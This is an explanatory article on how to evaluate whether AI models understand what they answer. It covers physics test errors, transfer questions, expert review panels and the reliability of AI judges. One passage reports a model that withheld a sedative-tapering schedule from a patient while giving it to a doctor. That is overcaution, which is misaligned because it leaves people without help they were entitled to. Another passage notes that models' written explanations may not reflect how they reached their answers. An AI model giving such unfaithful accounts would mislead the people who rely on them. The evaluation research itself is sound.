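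The models had to describe the picture, reason about the physics and then choose an answer, so Tufino and colleagues could see where the written explanation went wrong. Most failures came from misread pictures. In one question, Alice is on a boat moving along a river when a drone flies straight across. The question is how fast the drone moves from Alice's point of view. If v is the drone's speed seen from the bank, b is the boat's speed, and θ is the angle between their paths, the speed that Alice sees is

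u = √(v² + b² − 2vb cos θ)

The paths are at right angles, so cos θ = 0 and u is always greater than v. GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" all 30 times, on a question that 84% of students got right. It had wrongly described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. If that were true, u could be larger or smaller than v, depending on the speeds, and the model's answer would be correct. The model had combined the velocities correctly for the directions it described, whereas a teacher who saw a student choose this option might suspect that the student didn't know how to combine velocities.

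The comparison between the models is not quite fair, because GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI's interface would not let Tufino and colleagues use reasoning and also fix the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The Gemini models ran with reasoning on. When Tufino and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning on, its average rose to about 85%, and most of the errors in physics disappeared:

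| Question | Main fault with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone seen from a boat | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| Liquid on a slope without friction | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% | 21% |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% | 39% |
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% | 81% |
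| Average of all 21 questions | | 73% | 85% | 86% | 62% |

In the pendulum question, gravity no longer seems to act on the pendulum once it is in free fall, so its rigid rod keeps the weight moving in a circle. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 sometimes predicted that the weight would move in a straight line, then chose a parabola as the nearest option. With reasoning, it answered correctly every time.

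Models also gave right answers for wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture of the frictionless slope in 23 of 30 runs but always answered correctly, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options. In one run on the slope with friction, GPT-5.2 argued that the liquid's surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is impossible, and then picked the right answer by misreading the picture. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Claude's account of its addition shows, so these explanations are less informative than they seem.

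When the models were wrong, they tended to repeat the same wrong option, while students' answers varied more. That is partly because running one model 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students. The statistical test behind the finding also includes right answers, so high accuracy alone makes a model's answers look concentrated.

The models' choice of distractors is more revealing. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 made at least one mistake on 11 questions. Its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them, and it got each of those four right at least three-quarters of the time. On the questions it failed most often, it favoured a different distractor from the students' most common one. This supports the suspicion that models can misunderstand, or at least misread, in ways that a test built from students' mistakes is not designed to detect.

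Newer models make fewer of the errors that such tests detect. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what short programs do, with wrong answers based on 30 known misconceptions. Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got every question right. When told to answer like a student with a particular misconception, Opus 5 chose the expected wrong answer 97% of the time. A perfect score is good evidence that a model doesn't make these beginners' mistakes on simple programs, but it provides little evidence about misconceptions outside those 30.

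### How a transfer question works

A question based on a new case can expose a wrong rule even if nobody has catalogued that rule. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the general point that perfect exam scores don't guarantee understanding, and suggests probing with hard cases and with questions about what would happen if something were different. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' accuracy drops sharply on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10.

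In the screening example, the obvious thing to change is how common the disease is. Suppose that it affects 10% of people instead of 1%, while the test still detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 healthy people, 81 also test positive. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore 90 in 171, or about 53%:

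(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.09) ≈ 0.53

Someone who confuses the detection rate with the chance of illness will still say 90%, because the detection rate hasn't changed. The question also catches a model that has memorised the answer to the original problem, which teachers have used for years. These are the answers that four ways of thinking would give:

| Way of thinking | 1% have the disease | 10% have it | 50% have it |
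|---|---|---|---|
| Combines all three percentages correctly | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| Confuses the detection rate with the chance of illness | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Repeats the memorised answer | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Multiplies the disease rate by the detection rate | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

The last column shows that a new case is not always a good test. If half of all people have the disease, the correct answer is 91%, and someone with the most common misconception says 90%, so anyone marking rounded answers would probably pass both. The evaluator has to work out in advance the answer each mistaken rule would give, and choose a case where the answers differ.

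Asking about a second positive result is another useful test. Bayes' rule is easier to apply here with odds, the number of people who are ill for each person who is healthy. A positive result is ten times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (0.90 / 0.09), so it multiplies the odds by ten. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 10 to 99 after one positive result, and reach 100 to 99 after two, a chance of about 50%. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If whatever caused a first false positive is likely to cause another, the second result adds less, and someone who understands the problem should be able to explain why.

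One or two transfer questions may still not be enough. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of tasks for each of the 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. It passed 70% of the sets overall but failed at least one set for 15 of the puzzles. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the case and also ask each question several times, because a single wrong answer might be a slip.

The evaluator also needs to ask for more than a number. A model could put the figures into Bayes' rule correctly every time and still tell everyone who tests positive to start treatment and take months off work. The evaluator can check for this by asking what someone who tests positive should do if 1% of people have the disease, and again if 50% do. A positive result means a 9% chance of illness in the first case and 91% in the second, so a model that gives the same advice in both isn't using the probability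 it calculated.

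## What do panels of experts find that claim checkers miss?

An evaluator has to understand a subject to write a good transfer question about it. Few people understand specialised fields, so some researchers have recruited panels of specialists to write questions and grade the answers.

### The superconductivity panel

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, usually only near absolute zero. In 1986 physicists found that some ceramics containing copper, called cuprates, can do this at much higher temperatures (up to about −140°C), and they still disagree about why. Much of the research is about how cuprates change with doping, which means altering a material's chemistry to add or remove charge carriers.

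Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, 2025) tested whether AI systems could answer questions about a research field as an expert would. They started from 15 review articles that experts had recommended, collected the papers these cite, and added 28 newer ones. A language model then filtered out the theoretical papers, leaving 1,726 experimental ones. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions about the field.

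Six systems answered them. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. Google's NotebookLM and a custom system that Guo and colleagues built answered from the 1,726 papers. The experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, giving 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad on each of these criteria:

- balance, meaning that the answer presents the main views where physicists disagree
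- comprehensiveness, meaning that no known experimental facts are missing
- succinctness
- evidence, meaning that the answer relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them
- relevance of images, for the two systems that regularly supplied them

They could also add comments. Nine experts graded the text, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the images.

NotebookLM scored significantly higher than every other system on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Good sources alone don't explain this lead, because the custom system had the same papers and its comprehensiveness scores did not differ significantly from those of any web-based system.

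The answers date from December 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all the ones that wrote them. The study shows what a panel can detect, but not how current models would perform.

### Which failures could a claim checker have caught?

All six systems did well on questions whose answer is a specific number. For example, they all gave satisfactory answers when asked at what doping level the electrons in one cuprate undergo a change called the Lifshitz transition. A claim checker would also do well on such questions, because it can look up the number.

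The systems did poorly when they had to connect different experiments. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a doping level at which the material would change phase even at absolute zero. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. Some of the missing experiments were in the database, but the systems did not identify them as relevant because those papers did not mention quantum critical points. Factual precision would not reveal these omissions. A measure of recall could if experts wrote the list of expected facts, but a list that software compiled by searching for "quantum critical point" would probably miss the same experiments.

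The systems also cited old findings without the later correction. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs, and the pairing can be about equally strong in every direction (s-wave) or vary with direction (d-wave). Early experiments suggested s-wave pairing in one group of cuprates, but later work revised this. NotebookLM reported the s-wave proposal and added that other evidence pointed to d-wave pairing in some of these materials, but it did not explain that the newer evidence had changed physicists' minds. A claim checker would probably pass both statements, since researchers did propose s-wave pairing and there is evidence for d-wave pairing. If NotebookLM had written that these cuprates have s-wave pairing, a checker could have caught the error, but only if its search found the newer papers.

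Another failure was presenting speculation as consensus. *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a later account by two of the study's authors, reports that the web-based systems tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. A claim checker could easily repeat this mistake, because a speculative paper supports the theory it proposes. To avoid it, the checker would need to compare several sources and work out how widely physicists accept each theory.

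The panel also wanted the systems to use published graphs and images. One question was about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form when a magnetic field enters a superconductor. The experts had in mind an image in which a vortex is about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across, but neither system that supplied images found it. A text-only checker wouldn't detect that the image was missing.

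Some of the errors were ordinary factual ones. NotebookLM's answer about pairing attributed one result partly to neutron scattering. That technique does not measure pairing symmetry, and none of the sources provided for the answer mention it. The answer also cited two papers unrelated to cuprates. A claim checker that opened the cited papers should catch both errors, probably faster than a physicist would.

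Guo and colleagues describe these patterns without counting them, so the study doesn't show what share of the errors a claim checker would have missed.

More recent work suggests models can recover the main outlines of this debate. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to score how strongly nearly 18,000 papers supported each of nine explanations of superconductivity. Many of the patterns matched what specialists already believed, such as which experiments tend to support which explanation. But overall patterns can be right even if the model misreads many papers, and scoring papers in bulk is a different task from answering a physicist's question.

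### Later panels in physics, mathematics and medicine

With stronger models, experts may find more errors in a test's questions and grading than in the models' answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six sets of physics questions and GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to them. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the questions or reference answers, 95 were in the grading, and 19 were the model's. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On CritPt, a set of research-level questions, the model scored 32.3% on the original 70 questions and 87.5% on the 54 that remained after experts reviewed and repaired the set.

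Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions that the model still usually got wrong, and found that some of the errors were conceptual. One question was about a projectile that explodes in flight. The model applied a correct principle about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any single moment. In another question, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, as the question asked. A claim checker would pass the principle in the first answer and the three numbers in the second. The grading covered only final answers, so it could not reveal right answers that the model had reached for wrong reasons.

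Mathematicians read whole proofs for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 referees to assess 39 solutions that four systems produced for ten problems. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. At least one solution passed for seven of the problems, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

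The referees often complained that solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions stated that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. A claim checker could catch the bad citation by reading the cited paper, but a missing argument is harder to catch because there is nothing to check and the conclusion may be true.

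A solution can also be a valid proof of something other than what the problem asked. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper about one of the systems tested, describes an experiment in which mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, contributed open problems and commented on the system's answers. The paper reports that in two cases the system misread the problem and correctly solved an easier version of it.

First Proof released the results of a third batch of problems in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil system solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, while three other systems solved four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the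 scoring changed.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025; results updated in 2026) found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' medical advice were omissions, which factual precision does not measure. The study used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, with three ratings for each. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

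An omission doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the case. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a model that gave a doctor a schedule for gradually stopping a sedative but withheld it from a patient. The model had the information, so the omission came from caution about who was asking.

### Errors in answers about scientists' own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 error patterns in seven categories. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a team of scientists and AI researchers analysed the faults in a model's answers. Ten more scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the list with 120 questions about papers they had written. The table gives an example of each category. The last column, which is not part of the original list, applies the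 usual method of claim checking.

| Category | Example | Would checking each claim catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Differences of up to 16% between test results, when the paper reports 1% to 14% | Yes |
| Hallucination | A reference to page 13 of a ten-page article | Yes |
| Incomplete answer | The limits of a method, without the main one | Only with a list of expected points |
| Misread question | What a device does, when the question was how people make it | No |
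| Poor synthesis | Separate summaries of several papers, when the question was how the research developed | No |
| Formatting | Points "A" and "B" that the answer never defines | Not reliably |
| System failure | A claim that a paper has no numerical results, when they are in a table | Yes, if the checker can read the table |

A scientist asked how people make diffractive optics, devices that bend light, and said of the reply, "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made." Claim checking would give the reply a high score.

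Knowing the subject also helped scientists judge how much an omission mattered. One answer about testing a set of microphones left out a series of tests. An AI developer noted only that crucial information was missing, but a scientist who had worked on the research knew that the missing tests were the main ones and that most of the lessons for improving the equipment had come from them.

But the scientists missed some errors that a claim checker would find easily. Before they saw a checklist, only one of the ten noticed any made-up citation details. With a 34-question checklist, more did, though the number is five in the paper's text and eight in its table. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the answers again. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating the checks on citations and notation, and leaving experts to judge whether an answer addresses the question and captures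 the main point.

All the answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now very old model, so the frequency of each error is weak evidence about current systems. The categories of error may still apply, since Ansari and colleagues also found GPT-5.6-Sol answering a different question from the one asked.

### Errors that students may not notice

Scientists who read answers about their own work are unusually able to spot mistakes, an advantage that students lack. Herklotz and colleagues therefore divide the errors in GPT-4's exam feedback into those that students should notice and convincing explanations that could teach them something false. The rejected answer of 0.3021 euros is in the first group, and the confusion about ordinal variables is in the second.

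Some errors are hard to classify as ones a claim checker would catch or miss, because the result can depend on the source it checks against. In one exam question, a variable recorded only whether a household had children. In 30 pieces of feedback, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who reread the question might notice the error, but another might learn to interpret a difference between households with and without children as the effect of each extra child. A claim checker could catch the error by comparing the feedback with the exam question. If it used a statistics textbook instead, it might pass the explanation, which would be correct for a variable that counted children.

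The errors were also more common in feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed help. About 11% of that feedback contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers.

Herklotz and colleagues did not test which errors students noticed, so the division is their own judgement. In a survey, 93% of the students who responded rated the feedback as useful, but this doesn't show whether they had seen the mistakes. The experts may have missed some too. One author read all the feedback and a second checked only the items the first had flagged, so any error the first reader overlooked was not counted.

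### Cost, disagreement and the limits of rubrics

In the superconductivity study, six systems each answered 67 questions, giving 402 answers. Grading each answer on the four text criteria takes 1,608 grades. If an expert needs 15 minutes per answer (an invented figure), the grading would take about 100 hours, plus about 17 for each new model. Guo and colleagues call the work laborious and expensive, and say it does not scale to other fields or newer models. Their preprint appeared almost a year after the systems had answered the questions. Few people are qualified to do the grading, and Venugopalan and Kim call such expertise "both essential and rare".

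First Proof had the same problem. Its first batch had no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second batch, they recruited three referees per problem, held a two-day meeting at Harvard, and gave each referee some research funding. Producing a solution can be much easier to arrange than this kind of review. The ProofCouncil system's attempts at its test problems cost about $213 each.

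Wu and colleagues reduce the work by having physicians rate possible actions once, so that evaluators can reuse the ratings for new models. But experts may disagree. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement on whether actions were appropriate, but they count ratings up to two points apart as agreement. Physicians agreed less in Gringras's study, where they graded omissions in whole answers. An AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.571 (1 is perfect agreement).

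Experts sometimes disagree because they value different things. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, some scientists wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount too wordy. Leaving disputed cases out of an evaluation makes its labels clearer, but it also removes cases that even specialists found hard to judge. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) did this when it turned First Proof's second batch into a test for automatic graders, keeping only solutions on which the referees agreed.

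Experts also make mistakes when they write questions. Venugopalan and Kim describe CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, as a more rigorous successor to the superconductivity test. Expert researchers wrote the CMT-Benchmark questions, but the physicists working with Ansari and colleagues had to repair 29 of them and drop another.

Rubrics make grading more consistent, but a list of expected points can miss an unexpected misunderstanding. A grader who only checked whether an answer mentioned all ten lines of evidence for a quantum critical point would give it full marks even if it treated several measurements of one effect as independent evidence. Rubrics can also penalize good answers that take an unexpected route. In First Proof's second batch, one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed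 the referees. A grader using a checklist of the steps in the human solution could have marked it down.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues let the ten scientists comment freely before showing them the checklist, and the comments revealed three kinds of hallucination that the checklist did not cover. One was the false technical explanation. When a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the model replied that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The scientist pointed out that these devices work by diffraction and that the other three are different processes.

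## Can an AI judge replace the expert?

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 benchmarks for AI-written research reports, all of which rely on an AI judge. Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people.

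### Two ways to use a judge

In the simplest design, the judge reads the whole answer and either scores it or picks the better of two answers. It can therefore assess things that a claim checker ignores, such as advice, the order of events and the links between facts. For example, a judge able to reason correctly about the problem can pick the reply to the positive test that advises a second test, even though both replies make the same five true claims. The MontageLie results are some evidence that reading the whole text helps, since gpt-4o-mini did better when judging whole summaries than FActScore did using the same model.

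AI judges are more accurate when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, asked language models to pick the better of two research reports on the same question. The models were right 24.8 percentage points more often, on average, when they saw both reports together than when they scored each one alone. Reports scored alone tended to get an 80 or an 85, which produced many ties. But a comparison shows only which answer is better, so the judge could still name a winner if both replies told the person to start treatment at once.

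The other common design gives the judge a rubric. Experts, or sometimes another model, list what a good answer should contain and weight each item by importance. The judge decides whether the answer contains each item, and the score is the weight of the items it contains divided by the total weight, as in weighted recall.

Here is an invented rubric for the screening question:

| Criterion | Weight | Met by the original reply? |
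|---|---|---|
| Explains that most people with a positive result are healthy | 3 | No |
| Advises a second test before any treatment | 3 | No |
| Gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate | 1 | Yes |
| Mentions that early treatment helps | 1 | Yes |

The reply scores 2/8, or 25%, although its factual precision is 100%. A rubric can cover advice and explanations as well as facts, and the expert only has to write it once. A judge working without a rubric might still notice mistakes that the rubric's writer did not expect.

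Without a rubric, though, judges often look at the wrong things. One question in Liu and Zhong's benchmark concerned two ways of training small models: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and distillation, in which it learns from a larger model. The experts' rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report covered this and scored 0.556, while the other covered mainly the evidence for reinforcement learning and scored 0.333. Three judges without the rubric all preferred the second report. Of the 52 failures the researchers analysed by hand, 63.5% came from judging features the rubric did not ask about. In about 8%, the judge lacked some knowledge and treated true facts as made up. In another 8%, it overlooked missing or fictional references, often because the report was full of precise numbers.

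These figures depend on the rubric scores being right, and AI models produced those scores too. Reviewers who had doctorates or were studying for them removed only the cases where they completely disagreed with the result. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements between AI judges.

### How often do judges agree with experts?

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*. They had an AI system carry out small machine-learning projects and write them up, then asked GPT-5.5 which of two reports was better. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts, while two experts judging the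 same pair agreed 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may agree with experts no more often than they agree with each other.

A judge can also agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, without knowing more than they do. Suppose four of five experts prefer the first of two reports. A judge that picks it agrees with 80% of the experts, but two experts chosen at random agree only 60% of the time, because four of the ten possible pairs include the dissenter. If the dissenter was the only expert to notice a serious mistake in that report, the judge reaches 80% because it missed the mistake, as the other four did.

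*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked rubric scores instead of preferences. An AI judge scored ten research reports on a total of 254 criteria, and five people with research experience marked each score, together with the judge's reasoning, as reasonable or unreasonable. They chose "reasonable" in 97.5% of their verdicts, and all five did so on 88.6% of the criteria. This shows that the judge's scores were rarely absurd. But the annotators saw each score and the reasoning for it before giving their verdicts, and accepting a score is easier than arriving at it independently. The reports came from a benchmark that spans 22 fields, so the five annotators are unlikely to have been specialists in all the topics.

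People seem to defer to an AI judge less readily when they have specialist knowledge. Hwang and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI asked experts to mark irrelevant paragraphs in research reports, then showed them the judge's reasons wherever it disagreed. Experts who knew the exact topic switched to the judge's answer less often than those who knew only the general area, and more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion.

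This was part of a larger experiment on expertise. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded reports that several AI systems had written in answer to questions about computer science. It used four measures:

- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- answer recall, the share of the rubric's points that the report covers
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
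- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the average of the four. For the "near-expert" results, four experts each chose five existing questions in or near their field. For the "deep-expert" results, five experts each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Both groups rated three reports per question on the same measures as the judge. Hwang and colleagues then counted how often the judge and the expert favoured the same report in a pair, or both called it a tie. They also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

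| Measure | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. All five correlations are lower for the deep experts, which supports this, but the agreement percentages are mixed. Agreement with the deep experts was lower on the overall score and citation recall, higher on answer relevance, and about the same on the other two measures.

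The samples were also small, with 60 pairs for the near-experts and 75 for the deep experts, and the two sets covered different questions. Even if every pair were independent, chance would often produce a gap of eight or nine points, and the largest gap in agreement is 11.4 points. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that judges fall short of real specialists, but it can't show by how much.

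Experts also often disagree about which report is better, so no judge could agree with all of them. In a separate set of comparisons, where people ranked reports by preference, two experts agreed on 55% of pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. Switching to other 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed the judge's agreement rate by only a few percentage points.

### When judges agree with each other

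If experts are too expensive, an evaluator might use a second AI judge to check the first. This works only if the two make different mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues collected about 3,000 comparisons of literature reviews, which summarise and organise the research on a topic, from 105 experts. People wrote some of the drafts and nine AI systems wrote the rest. The experts judged only topics they knew and could not see who wrote each draft. Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, and measured how often it agreed with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

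| Criterion | Two experts agree | Two AI judges agree | Qwen3 agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83.3% | 78.3% | 58.6% |
| Support for claims | 55.6% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Structure | 63.9% | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 73.9% | 62.0% |
| Overall usefulness | 86.1% | 74.7% | 60.6% |

On overall usefulness and coverage, the experts largely agreed with each other, and so did the AI judges, but Qwen3 agreed with the experts much less often. On the other three criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other more than the experts did. Zhao and colleagues' figures show this for structure and research suggestions, although their text says the opposite. Qwen3's low agreement with the experts on these three criteria is weaker evidence against it, because the experts often disagreed with each other too. The last column is not strictly comparable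 with the others, because it gives the judge half credit whenever the experts had no preference.

Much of the disagreement between Qwen3 and the experts was over the human drafts. The experts ranked these first overall, while Qwen3 ranked them eighth out of ten. Without the human drafts, the two rankings of the nine AI systems differ only by two swaps between neighbours. Qwen3 was therefore good at comparing AI systems with each other but very poor at judging whether any of them matched a person. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both AI judges reward polished, model-like prose. If they do, checking one judge against the other would not reveal this preference.

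People can also share a mistake. If you picked two of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists at random, there would be a 36% chance that both gave the most common wrong answer, and their agreement would make that answer look more trustworthy.

Expert examples can correct some of this bias. Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen3 past expert verdicts on similar drafts, along with research suggestions from human-written reviews. For overall usefulness, the correlation between its ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to 0.792. This brings the judge closer to what experts usually prefer, but the experiment did not test whether it also became better at noticing a serious mistake.

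### How background knowledge can hide an error

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models can detect errors introduced into correct definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software terms and falsified each one, either by deleting one phrase or by swapping key words for related ones. They then asked six model configurations whether each original and each falsified version was correct.

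| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Deleted phrase: rejected | Swapped words: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

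Most of the models caught a high share of the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for example, caught 96.2% of the false definitions and rejected 83.7% of the correct ones, often for faults it had invented. Averaging the success rates on correct and false definitions gives scores between 56% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

Every model was worse at detecting a missing phrase than a wrong word. One definition was for standby redundancy, which means keeping a spare part switched off until the main part fails. In the falsified version, the spare stays off until "a failure occurs", with no mention of what fails. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this and supplied the missing information itself, describing the spare in its explanation as taking over when the primary element fails. Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, in which a computer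 moves data from storage into main memory only when a program needs it. The falsified definition left out where the data goes, but Opus wrote that it goes into main memory and accepted the definition.

Ejaz and colleagues found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. They suggest that the reasoning models used their broader knowledge to fill in what was missing, while the others read more literally. This explanation fits the examples, but the count only weakly supports it, because the models without reasoning rejected most definitions whether or not anything was wrong. Some of the shortened definitions are also arguably acceptable. One explained "conversational" as describing a system in which the interaction resembles a human dialogue, without saying that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many people would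 accept that, and Opus often seems to have made similar allowances. In 62% of a sample of its wrong acceptances, it had engaged with the change or noticed it and still called the definition correct.

The same thing can happen to a human expert. Someone who knows a subject well reads a sentence and recalls the missing qualification, so the sentence seems complete. A beginner can't supply that qualification and learns only what the sentence says. The expert is then judging whether the text fits what they know, when they need to judge what it would teach someone who doesn't know the subject yet.

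This could easily affect rubric scores too. A judge that knows Bayes' rule might credit a reply for explaining a conclusion that the reply's percentages only imply. In the superconductivity study, a judge who knew the history of the pairing debate could have mentally filled in the link that NotebookLM's answer left out, without noticing the gap.

A simple precaution would be to have the judge quote the words that meet each criterion. The judge could not quote the phrase about the primary element, because that phrase was deleted. Ejaz and colleagues used only one short prompt, so their experiment doesn't show how much this instruction would help.

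### Agreement and detection

Suppose an expert reads 100 answers and finds that five contain a serious conceptual error. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the expert 95% of the time and catches none of the errors. Two other invented judges show how little the agreement figure reveals:

| Judge | Bad answers caught (of 5) | Good answers wrongly flagged (of 95) | Agreement with the expert |
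|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Flags selectively | 4 | 8 | 91% |
| Flags almost everything | 5 | 80 | 20% |

The second judge has lower agreement than the first but is far more useful. An expert who reads only the 12 answers it flags will find four of the five errors. The third judge catches all five but leaves the expert with 85 answers to read. GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way when it checked definitions without reasoning. To tell these judges apart, an evaluator needs to know both how many bad answers they catch and how many good ones they flag.

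Averaging over many answers hides missed errors even more thoroughly. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at comparisons on which the experts agreed, the judge's ranking of whole systems correlated with the experts' at 0.60, but its verdicts on individual reports correlated at only 0.36. Leaving out one system, whose reports the judge consistently rated higher than the experts did, raised the system-level correlation to 1.00. Such a judge could be useful to a company choosing between systems, but someone relying on a single answer needs the judge to be right about that answer.

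*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) is the clearest case of high agreement but poor detection. Researchers gave four models 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. The models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper, and three experts per paper answered many of the same questions. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and it rated each paper's reliability similarly.

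A researcher on the team had also found 13 places where a paper contradicted itself. GPT-5 found one of them when it read the full papers, and 12 when the team showed it only the relevant passages. The team attributes the difference to the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. But showing a model the right passage also tells it where to look, and models trained to criticise or debate are meant to give a judge that kind of help.

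The contradictions were too minor to affect the papers' reliability much, so GPT-5 could miss nearly all of them and still give sensible ratings. In the full papers, GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human researcher had missed, though it also reported two that were not real. Combining the expert's and the model's separate findings would have identified more contradictions than either found alone, but their agreement on the ratings did not show this.

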